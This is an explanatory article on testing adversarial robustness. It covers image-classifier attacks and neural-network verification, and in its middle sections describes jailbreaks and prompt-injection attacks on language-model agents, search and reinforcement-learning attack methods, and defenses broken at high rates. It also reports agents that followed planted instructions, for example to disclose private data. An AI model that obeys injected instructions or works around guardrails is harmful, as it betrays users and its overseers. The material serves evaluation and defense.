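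On ImageNet, the usual budget is half as large, 4/255. The best model in RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 59.68%. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reached 71.0%, with 83.9% ordinary accuracy, but their model isn't in RobustBench's table. They beat the previous ℓ∞ record by 11.4 points, again mainly through scale. They first trained the model on billions of low-resolution samples from a web-scale image collection.

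### Changes outside the budget

A result for one budget does not automatically apply to another. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph slightly, for a total Euclidean (ℓ2) distance of up to 1.74. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 forbids a change that large, but lets the attacker change a single value by 0.5, or about 127 levels, if the others stay the same. The ℓ∞ budget forbids that change, so neither test covers every attack the other allows.

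Some robustness to one kind of change carries over to others. Wang and colleagues' ImageNet model, trained against ℓ∞ changes, kept 70.4% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks but only 46.7% under ℓ1 attacks, which limit the total size of the changes. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) found that small changes to the architecture and training scheme improved robustness to ℓ∞ changes, and improved it even more for kinds of change not used in training. A developer can use such results to choose a model, but needs to test it separately under each norm that the robustness claim covers.

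A network's robust accuracy at one attack budget is only an upper limit on its robust accuracy at a larger budget in the same norm, because the attacker can still make all the smaller changes. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, robust accuracy was 62.12% at 4/255, 42.43% at 8/255, and 32.13% at 12/255, even with a network trained for each budget. Ordinary accuracy also fell, from 85.71% to 71.12%.

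Croce and colleagues tested three adversarially trained networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with heavy simulated fog. The networks classified between 22.0% and 38.8% of them correctly, while an ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly. Adversarial training helps on average across common corruptions, so fog is an exception, but a serious one for a developer who sells cameras for cars.

Rotations can also fall far outside the budget. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees may turn a white pixel at the edge of an object black, a change of 255 levels where the budget allows 8. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn in *Position* that threat models based on these norms are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts.

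A patch attack changes a small part of the image as much as the attacker likes, for example with a sticker on a road sign. An ℓ∞ test does not measure whether the classifier withstands this attack. Physical stickers are harder to test because the camera's distance and angle and the lighting may vary. A relevant threat model would limit the sticker's size and position and specify those viewing conditions. The tester would then need to measure the attack's success across them, preferably with printed stickers and real cameras.

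### Planted examples with wrong labels

Jung and Szyller designed an audit to find the inputs that are easiest to attack, which averages such as robust accuracy do not show. They used a reference model to choose 500 CIFAR-10 training photographs, 1% of the total, that seemed easy to push into another class. They gave each photograph the wrong label that the reference model ranked most likely, then ran adversarial training as usual. They called the mislabeled photographs canaries.

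The network learned the wrong label for 67.4% of the canaries. For each of these, Jung and Szyller ran 20 steps of PGD to see whether a change within 8/255 would restore the original, correct label. It did for 91.10% of them, and a change within 4/255 was enough for 61.13%. The standard test, which tries to turn right answers into wrong ones, succeeded on only 36.82% of the photographs the network had classified correctly. With two other forms of adversarial training, PGD restored the correct label for 88.59% and 64.29% of such canaries, although all three networks had robust accuracies of about 50% to 53%.

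The figures 36.82% and 91.10% measure different things, so the gap between them is less alarming than it looks. The audit used photographs chosen because their classifications were easy to change, and it turned wrong answers into right ones, while an attacker usually wants the reverse. A network that has learned to call one particular cat a dog has also seen thousands of correctly labeled cats, so it's not surprising that a small change can restore the answer "cat."

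Jung and Szyller's control supports this reading. They matched the canaries with 500 similar photographs whose labels they did not change. The network misclassified 119 of these in the expected way, and small changes corrected 118 of those 119 (99.16%). The wrong labels were therefore not necessary for high recovery. They mainly made the network's initial answers wrong more often.

Another experiment used planted outside photographs with correct labels and tested whether attacks could turn the right answers into wrong ones. The attacks succeeded 8% to 29% of the time, below the standard test's rate of about 38% for that form of training. The comparison isn't exact, because these attacks had to produce one particular wrong label, which is harder than producing any wrong label. But the results give no sign that correctly labeled planted examples are unusually vulnerable to attack.

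The audit is therefore good evidence that some wrong answers are unstable and that networks with similar robust accuracies can differ in this respect, but it is not evidence that an attacker could change 91% of a network's correct answers. It also requires retraining the network with some wrong labels, so an outsider can't run it on a finished product. A tester could look for weak spots in a finished classifier by choosing correctly classified photographs that seem closest to another class and reporting the smallest budget at which the classifier gets each one wrong.

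### What a developer can claim from attacks

Suppose a developer has run AutoAttack and a set of adaptive attacks on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs, and 73.7% survived everything. The strongest claim these tests support would read:

*Version 3.0 correctly labeled 73.7% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs after AutoAttack and every adaptive attack listed here, with white-box access and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and the developer knows of no attack within those limits that lowers this figure.*

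For new photographs of the same kind, sampling error adds about 0.9 points in either direction. The developer can't claim that "at least 73.7% withstand any attack within the budget," because the test shows only that at most 73.7% of those 10,000 photographs do. Establishing a minimum requires a proof.

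## Testing language models and agents with attacks

People attack language models in two main ways. In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to do something its developer meant it to refuse, such as explaining how to make a weapon. In a prompt injection, someone else plants instructions in something the model reads, such as an email, web page or file, and the user is usually the victim. Injections are most dangerous for agents, which are models that can use tools to take actions such as sending email or deleting files.

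Developers test for both by attacking their own models, as they do with image classifiers, but text has no agreed perturbation budget. A limit on the number of changed words would make little sense, because changing one word can reverse a request's meaning while a complete rewording can preserve it. Threat models for language models instead specify where the attacker can write, what they can see, and how many attempts they get. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes white-box attackers, attackers who see the model's answers and the probabilities behind them, and attackers who see only the answers.

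Success is also harder to define. An image classifier's answer either matches the label or doesn't, but someone has to judge whether a reply gives real help with a harmful request. Testers often use another language model for this because there are thousands of replies to judge. Agents can be easier to score, because a program can check whether the agent took a specific action, such as sending an email.

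The best attackers of language models are often people. With images, simple algorithms such as PGD find errors far more reliably than a person could, but text is harder to search because there is no word halfway between two others. Nasr and colleagues note that one well-known gradient attack needs about 256,000 queries to optimize a string of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). They also note that human experts routinely outperform such attacks by trial and error.

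### Twelve defenses under stronger attacks

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported attacks on 12 published defenses. The original papers for most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero. Some of the defenses add instructions to the prompt, such as by repeating the user's request after the untrusted material. Others train the model on examples of attacks, put a separate detector before or after the model, or run a check that the attacker is assumed not to know about.

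The researchers used four types of attack. Gradient-based attacks use the model's internals, as PGD does. Reinforcement learning attacks train a second language model to propose attacks, rewarding it for those that work. Search attacks keep a pool of attempts and have a language model vary the most promising ones. Human attacks came from an online competition with more than 500 participants. For each defense, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to succeed.

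The attacks broke most of the defenses more than 90% of the time. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks, failed in 100% of cases. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, had a reported attack success rate of 2%, which the search attack raised to 96%. The gap between attacks was widest when MetaSecAlign was combined with Spotlighting, a defense that marks which text the model should trust: the benchmark's fixed attack succeeded 1% of the time and the search attack 99%.

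These are the results for seven defenses on two other models, in simulated office tasks where an injection tries to make the agent do something harmful:

| Defense | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
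| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defense, but the search attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios. A developer who ran only the fixed attack would have found nothing to fix. PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini, but with it the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks.

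The fixed attack used one template per scenario, while the search could make up to 800 queries, so some of the gap comes from the number of attempts. But successful searches against Gemini usually took far fewer, with a median of 13 to 46 queries depending on the defense. The search also had advantages that a real attacker might lack, such as access to the detectors' confidence scores. Someone who plants text on a web page may never see how an agent responds, though they can often test the attack on their own copy of the product.

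Nasr and colleagues picked the 12 defenses to cover a range of techniques, so the results don't show what share of all defenses would fail. The results also can't be used to rank all 12, because many were tested on different benchmarks. The attacks were less successful against GPT-5 Mini. The researchers believe a bigger search would break it too, but they did not run one.

The same thing happened more recently to JBShield, a defense that looks for signs of a jailbreak in a model's internal activity. Its reported attack success rate was 0% in some settings. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) designed an attack for it that succeeded 46.2% of the time on average and 53.4% at best. They then built a replacement, and their best attack on it succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. This result is promising, but they tested their own defense, and many image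 defenses had withstood their developers' attacks before outsiders broke them.

### What the human attackers added

The competition and the search attack shared 29 scenarios. In each scenario, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favors the humans because many people tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

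Participants found 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON. These counts do not show how much stronger one defense is than another, because each was tested on different tasks and the prizes affected the counts. The organizers paid $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge and split $14,600 among the top seven competitors. Shorter attacks also earned higher scores, so participants who had already broken a defense had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions.

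The success rates per submission are also hard to interpret. On one Gemini model, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. The detector probably did not make the model easier to attack. Open competitions attract experts, beginners and people who submit the same thing repeatedly, and the mix can change from one challenge to the next. A successful attack in a public test is strong evidence that the system can be broken, but the value of a test in which nobody succeeds depends on how many skilled people tried, for how long, and what they stood to win.

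### Success after k attempts

An attack success rate can be the share of attempts that succeed or the share of targets that an attacker breaks within some number of attempts. The two can differ enormously. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63%. A developer may therefore report 1% and a critic 63% for the same system.

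Real attempts are not independent. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, tests by the security firm Gray Swan found that strong injections against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If attempts were independent, a 4.7% success rate on each would give 38% within ten and 99% within 100.

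One likely reason is that some targets are much easier to break than others. Let p_i be the chance of success per attempt on target i, for m targets with average p̄. Even if attempts on the same target are independent,

share broken within k attempts = (1/m) Σ [ 1 − (1 − p_i)^k ] ≤ 1 − (1 − p̄)^k

In the extreme case, one target in twenty always breaks and the others never do, so the success rate is 5% whether the attacker makes one attempt or a thousand. The formula can also underestimate the rate, because an attacker who learns from each failure becomes more likely to succeed. A developer therefore has to measure the rate at the number of attempts the claim covers. If the rate is still rising at that point, as it was for Opus 4.5, more attempts would probably break more targets.

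OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a strict version of this measure for jailbreaks that develop over a conversation. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. The developer must define what counts as an attempt, since it could be a single message, a whole conversation or a search with hundreds of queries.

### When the judge is wrong

Suppose a share a of attacks really succeed. The judge recognizes a share s of those successes and mistakes a share f of the failures for successes. Then

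measured rate = s·a + f·(1 − a)

If 1% of attacks succeed, and the judge correctly labels 90% of the successes but also labels 5% of the failures as successes, the measured success rate is 5.85%. Most of the reported successes would be errors by the judge. If the rate at which the judge mislabels failures differs between models, the safer model can get the worse score.

The method used to judge replies can change how models rank. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, sent 250 attack prompts to each of seven small open models and scored the replies with two judges. The first counted a reply as a successful attack unless it was very short or contained a phrase from a list of standard refusals. The second was a language model that assessed the content. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest attack success rate of the seven under the first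 judge (40.8%) and the second lowest under the second (18.4%).

Much of the difference came from punctuation. The first judge missed refusals written with curly apostrophes because its list of refusals used straight ones. At least 49 of the 102 successes it counted against Llama-3.1-8B were refusals of this kind, and counting them as refusals lowers the success rate to 21.2%.

The second judge rated 29.1% of all replies as harmful or partly harmful, but only 2.6% as fully harmful, so the headline result depends mostly on whether partly harmful replies count. Niloy and Rahaman had not yet validated this judge against human labels, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much lower rates of harm.

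Using several judges can help remove false successes. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests and had five language models review every apparent success, counting it only if at least four agreed. This review can't recover real successes that the first check missed. An earlier version, *Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), used a majority of three judges and found that the strongest adaptive attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 on 11.5% of requests, or about 900 of them. In both versions, adaptive attacks caused most of the successful jailbreaks, while the models resisted nearly all attacks that only disguised a request in a fixed way.

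An automated attack optimized to maximize the judge's score may succeed by exploiting the judge's errors, without getting anything harmful from the model. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked their successful attacks by hand.

### What developers report

Some system cards, the documents developers publish with new models, now include attack success rates. The Claude figures below come from VentureBeat's account of Anthropic's February 2026 card. OpenAI ran two of the other tests with GPT-Red, its own automated attacker. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol under GPT-Red, and the remaining figures come from OpenAI's September card.

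| Model | Injection test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red | Average per attempt | 3.77% |
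| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red | Average per attempt | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Attacks collected by Gray Swan | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Attacks collected by Gray Swan | 15 | 8.5% |

Claude Opus 4.6 looks immune in one setting and easy to break in another, so a claim that it "resists prompt injection" would mean little without specifying the setting. GPT-5.6 Sol's results also vary widely. In another test from the same OpenAI card, an agent doing a browsing task could reach a simulated message board containing instructions to act improperly, such as by disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behavior, so 52% is not an estimate of what happens in ordinary use, and the earlier figure of 3.77% isn't one either.

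Astra did better than its predecessor in all three tests. The size of the improvement is less certain, because OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker using the GPT-Red approach and then used GPT-Red for the internal injection tests. Image classifiers can similarly do well against the attack used in training and badly against others. The Gray Swan result is more independent, but its 1,810 attacks date from April 2026 or earlier and OpenAI released Astra in September, so the attacks could not have been designed for it. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, defenses that held up against fixed attacks did worse against attacks designed for them.

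Even a 0.21% attack success rate is not negligible for an agent that reads a lot of hostile material. If the attempts were independent, 100 of them would have a 19% chance of at least one success.

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The jailbreak tests in the system card leave out the classifiers that screen the model's traffic in production, so they probably understate the robustness of the whole product. Some comparisons with older models also favor Astra, because OpenAI generated the prompts in its fixed jailbreak test to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI says those models' lower refusal rates are therefore expected. Half of those prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training, so the test better measures whether Astra can resist attacks it wasn't trained on.

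Other published results are harder to use. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark. That supports a ranking, but a buyer also needs the attack success rate and the number of attempts.

Outside testers can catch problems before release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how it tested several configurations of one OpenAI model for biological misuse. With the system-level classifiers off, an early version rarely refused one set of dangerous requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused them all. The versions with full production safeguards had refused them throughout. SecureBio had to test more than one configuration to see both the fault in the early model and the effects of the classifiers and the repair.

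Results also go out of date quickly. In November 2026, OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), and Anthropic released new models, announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). New tests are needed to know whether the figures in the table hold for these models.

In the Claude Code Auto Mode case of August 2026, two tests of the same product gave very different results. A commissioned test of this feature of Anthropic's coding agent ran 72 scenarios ten times each and found an attack success rate of 0.00%. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then reported success rates of 60% to 80% on a small sample. The figure of 0.00% is more precise than 72 scenarios can support, because the zero-failure bound still allows a rate of about 4%. But chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 4% and 60%, even with a small sample. The most likely explanation is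 that the 72 scenarios did not represent the attacks Rehberger used.

### A proof that no guardrails are enough?

Vassilev (2025) argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Guardrails include filters, rules and training that keep a model within its developer's policy. The journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the paper in May 2026. NIST, the US standards agency where Vassilev works, presented it as a mathematical proof that developers can't secure an AI system once and then leave it alone.

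Vassilev's argument starts with a policy that makes some prompts unacceptable. There are infinitely many unacceptable prompts, because adding harmless text to one gives a longer prompt that is still unacceptable. Vassilev represents the guardrails as a checker, a program that takes a statement T and a proposed proof p and returns 1 only if p proves T.

The next step comes from Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that a fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev uses a later version of this result, about the length of computer programs. For a number n and an unacceptable prompt x, let

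T = "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits"

Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. So T is true for infinitely many unacceptable prompts.

A program could go through all unacceptable prompts and all possible proofs, and output the first x for which the checker accepts a proof of T. It would have to contain the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits, and a fixed amount of other code, so for large n it would be much shorter than n bits. But if it ever output x, then a program shorter than n bits would have output x, and T would be false. The checker can therefore never accept a proof of T for any x, even though T is often true.

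Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy doesn't follow from the proof. The unprovable statement is about the length of programs that output a prompt, and a guardrail can block a prompt without knowing that length. The proof also imagines a program that goes through the unacceptable prompts. That program would have to recognize them, which is the task guardrails supposedly can't do perfectly.

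Vassilev's theorem also has simple counterexamples. A system that refuses every prompt has finite guardrails that nobody can get past, and so does one that answers only ten approved questions. Neither would be much use as a chatbot, so a theorem about real products would need to assume that the system is somewhat useful, and this one doesn't.

Vassilev gives a second version for real models, which limit the length of prompts. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a complete list of which ones to block exists in principle. Nobody could compile it because, as Vassilev notes, Earth lacks the resources to test every prompt. This obstacle is practical, and establishing it doesn't require Gödel's theorem.

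Developers should still expect some attacks to succeed, because attackers have broken many defenses that looked strong. NIST sensibly recommends that developers keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails, and limit the damage from a successful attack so that they can recover quickly.

Even if Vassilev's conclusion were true, it would show only that a successful prompt exists. The proof gives no method for finding one, so it leaves open how much effort an attack takes. Vassilev describes the aim as making new attacks cost more than attackers can afford. A developer could therefore still claim that attackers with a stated level of access break at most 5% of targets within 1,000 queries. Most of the 12 defenses would have failed such a test, since successful searches typically took between 13 and 110 queries. The claim is still testable, and a later defense might meet it.

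### Limiting what an agent can do

A developer can also assume that planted instructions will sometimes fool the model, and restrict what the agent can do when that happens. In a plan-then-execute design, the agent decides which actions to take before it reads any untrusted material. If a user asks it to summarize today's email and save the summary to a file, the plan contains only reading the email and saving the summary. If an email contains an instruction to send the user's passwords to a stranger, the software around the model doesn't carry it out, because that action isn't in the plan.

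Nasr and colleagues left out defenses of this kind, such as CaMeL, because their attacks were guaranteed to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Such a defense supports the claim that the agent will not send a message during this task, whatever the emails contain. This is a much stronger claim than a low attack success rate can support. The evidence comes mainly from checking the software that enforces the plan, which is far smaller and more predictable than a language model. A bug in that software would undermine the claim.

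Nasr and colleagues point out that designs with this guarantee work for a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce usefulness. For example, an agent can't plan every action in advance if the user asks it to do whatever the latest email from the accounts department requests. The researchers suggest testing these defenses on tasks where the right actions depend partly on what the agent reads. A fixed plan may also leave the content of each action exposed, so the planted email might still make the summary false even though it can't make the agent send a message.

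Another option is to require the user's approval for risky actions. OpenAI tested this in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, though not specifically with injections. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol a policy on when to ask for confirmation lowered its rate of harmful or unauthorized outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%. For GPT-6 Astra, the rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%. The policy was an instruction to the model, so a successful attack on the model may also override it. A payment tool that won't run until the user presses a button avoids this problem, but the user has to read the request before pressing.

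None of these restrictions does much against jailbreaks that ask for dangerous information, because the answer itself is harmful and the user who asked for it will approve it.

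## Proving that a given network is robust near an input

A program called a verifier can sometimes show that no permitted change to one input is harmful for one trained network. This requires reasoning about every permitted change at once, whereas an attack can only show that a harmful change exists.

### What the verifier has to prove

A classifier gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest. If it picks class y for an input x, its margin over another class j is the score of y minus the score of j. The prediction can't change while every margin stays positive, so the verifier has to prove

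f_y(x′) − f_j(x′) > 0, for every x′ within ε of x and every other class j

The proof is called a certificate for x. A verifier returns "proved" if it establishes that the inequality holds, "refuted" if it finds an x′ that breaks it, and "unknown" if it runs out of time or its calculation is too coarse to decide. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier sound if everything it reports as proved is true, and complete if it proves everything that is true. Suppose a developer runs PGD and reports "proved" whenever it finds no adversarial example. This method is complete, because PGD never finds an adversarial example where none exists, but it is not sound, because PGD can miss one that does. Even a sound verifier usually models the network in exact arithmetic, whereas a deployed network rounds its numbers.

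### Intervals

The simplest sound method is interval bound propagation, which calculates the lowest and highest value each neuron could take, layer by layer. Take a tiny network with inputs x1 and x2 and two neurons that happen to compute the same thing:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
margin = h1 − h2 + 0.3

ReLU, a very common building block of networks, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If the original input is (0.5, 0.5) and ε is 0.1, both inputs lie in [0.4, 0.6], and the intervals are:

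x1 + x2 is in [0.8, 1.2]
h1 and h2 are each in [0.8, 1.2]
h1 − h2 is in [0.8 − 1.2, 1.2 − 0.8] = [−0.4, 0.4]
margin is in [−0.1, 0.7]

The lower end is negative, so the verifier must return "unknown". But h1 and h2 are always equal, so the true margin is 0.3 and the network is robust. A margin of −0.1 would require h1 to be 0.8 while h2 is 1.2. Intervals allow this impossible combination because they include each neuron's range but not the dependence of both neurons on the same inputs. In a large network, thousands of neurons depend on the same pixels, and the error tends to grow with each layer.

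### Linear bounds

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced a method called CROWN, which keeps track of this dependence. It bounds each neuron by linear functions of the neuron's input and substitutes them backwards until only the network's inputs remain. In the example, x1 + x2 is always positive, so ReLU changes nothing and both neurons equal x1 + x2 exactly. Substituting gives

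margin = (x1 + x2) − (x1 + x2) + 0.3 = 0.3

The inputs cancel, and the verifier has its proof.

ReLU is harder to bound when its input z can be negative or positive. If z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the graph of ReLU has a bend at zero, and CROWN encloses it between two lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any slope α from 0 to 1

To find the lowest possible margin, CROWN uses the lower line for neurons that add to the margin and the upper line for neurons that subtract from it. It ends up with a linear function a·x′ + c of the inputs. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the lowest value of this function is

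a·x + c − ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + …)

If this lower bound is positive, the verifier has proved that the margin is positive too. The calculation is fast enough that Zhang and colleagues could compute a guaranteed radius for a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

### Branch and bound

Linear bounds can still be too loose. Change the example so that both neurons compute ReLU(x1 − x2) and the margin is h1 − h2 + 0.05, which is always 0.05. Now z = x1 − x2 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and the upper line is 0.5z + 0.1. The best choice for the lower line is 0.5z, and the bound on the margin is

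0.5z − (0.5z + 0.1) + 0.05 = −0.05

The answer is again "unknown". Branch and bound splits the problem at the bend, where z is zero. If z is at least zero, both neurons equal z. If z is at most zero, both neurons are zero. The margin is 0.05 in both cases, and together they cover every input, so the verifier has proved robustness.

In a larger network, the verifier splits on one undecided neuron, recalculates the bounds in each case, sets aside the cases it has proved, and splits the rest again. Once every ReLU in a case is settled, the network is linear there and the verifier can solve that case exactly. The method is therefore complete for ReLU networks, given enough time.

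A network with n undecided neurons can produce 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ when n is 300. In practice, though, one split often settles many other neurons. Using *Reluplex*, an early verifier, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) often found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons was enough to settle the rest.

### Why no known method is always fast

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. They started from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in computer science. A 3-SAT puzzle has a list of true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of three conditions to hold. The task is to determine whether any choice of values satisfies every clause.

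A neural network can encode such a puzzle. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and let q1, q2 and q3 be the three conditions in a clause. Then

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3)

is 1 if at least one condition holds and 0 if none does. The network computes y for each clause and adds up the results. With n clauses, the total can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution. (A few extra neurons force the inputs to stay very close to 0 or 1.) Any verifier that could always quickly decide whether the output can reach n could therefore quickly solve every 3-SAT puzzle. No known algorithm can do that, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

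*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that the problem is hard even for networks with one layer.

This result means that developers can't expect a verifier to work quickly on every network, and that a larger network may take vastly longer to verify than a slightly smaller one. It concerns the worst case, though, so it doesn't imply that any particular image classifier is hard to verify. An outsider can easily check a counterexample by running it through the network, but a proof may consist of an enormous number of cases. Unless the verifier records those cases in a form that another program can check, the outsider has to trust the verifier.

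### Networks for avoiding aircraft collisions

Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system had relied on a table of more than 2 gigabytes that listed what to do in each situation. Engineers had explored replacing it with 45 networks that together took up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 neurons, takes five numbers as input, such as the other aircraft's distance and speed, and outputs either "clear of conflict" or one of four kinds of turn.

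Engineers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still fail in a situation between two simulated ones. Verification covers the whole range, and Reluplex proved that 42 of the networks never output "clear of conflict" in specified situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. This is a much broader claim than stability near one input. Reluplex also found an input for which one network's output differed from the original table's, which confirmed a fault that engineers had seen in simulations.

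Proving one property took about 1.5 million splits and 110 hours of computing for 41 networks, and Reluplex timed out on the other four. Proof time rose steeply with the perturbation budget. For one input, proving robustness took 6 seconds with a budget of 0.01 and about four hours with a budget of 0.1.

Verifiers have improved greatly since then. In a 2026 competition, three tools answered all 186 questions about these networks in less than two minutes each. Branch and bound contributes a lot to this performance. Of the 139 properties that held, a deliberately simple tool called SuperSimple, which uses attacks and linear bounds but never splits the problem into cases, proved only 54.

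### The 2026 verification competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of this annual contest. Eleven teams had submitted tools by mid-July 2026, up from eight a year earlier (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The organizers ran the tools themselves on cloud computers of equal cost. The main track had 3,373 questions, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit.

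A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, lost 150 for a wrong answer, and scored zero for "unknown" or for running out of time. Under this scoring, a guess raises a tool's expected score only if it has more than a 15 in 16 chance of being right.

α,β-CROWN, which combines CROWN with branch and bound on graphics processors, won, as it had in 2025. It answered 3,164 questions (94%) correctly and one incorrectly. Vibecheck came second, with 3,108 correct answers and no wrong ones. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code.

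These are some of the winner's results. The last column counts wrong answers from all the tools except Agate. Agate was unfinished, and a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid. It accounted for 955 of the 1,135 wrong answers in the main track.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Questions | Proved | Refuted | Solved | Wrong answers, all tools but Agate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% | 4 |
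| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 100% | 140 |
| 3-SAT puzzles | 100 to 35,000 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 100% | 15 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Hidden counterexamples | 1.7 million | 60 | 14 | 45 | 98.3% | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80.0% | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 80.0% | 0 |
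| Networks trained for verification | not listed | 60 | 27 | 11 | 63.3% | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 61.5% | 0 |

A high share of solved questions doesn't mean that the networks are robust, because a question also counts as solved when a tool refutes robustness. On traffic signs, every solved question was a refutation.

The number of parameters is also a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. The properties allow changes to anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. Even a property that covers every value can be easy to prove if each value may change only slightly. α,β-CROWN also solved 99% of a benchmark on cameras that move or turn, but the movements in that benchmark can be as small as a hundredth of a millimeter.

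Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and a verifier certifies. The solved shares also don't measure this, because the CIFAR-100 benchmark leaves out images that plain CROWN could already certify, to make the questions harder. Ladner and colleagues give certified accuracies for the networks trained for verification, from a separate run on 10,000 test images with up to 1,000 seconds for each. With an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, one CIFAR-10 network had a certified accuracy of 66.04%, and α,β-CROWN ran out of time on another 6.58% of the images. The share of these images that the network classifies correctly under every permitted change is therefore between 66.04% and 72.62%. A wider network had a certified accuracy of 60.28%, with 14.33% undecided, so its range is 60.28% to 74.61%. The wider network may therefore be more robust than the first, even though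 its certified accuracy is lower.

### Wrong answers that nobody contradicts

The organizers' count of wrong answers includes missing or invalid counterexamples, so it doesn't measure how often a tool "proved" something false. Two tools, NeuralSAT and nnenum, produced all 140 wrong answers on sentence classification.

The competition can also miss false proofs. When tools disagree, the organizers check the counterexample, and if it is valid, the tools that reported a proof lose points. But if no tool finds a counterexample, a false proof earns the same 10 points as a true one.

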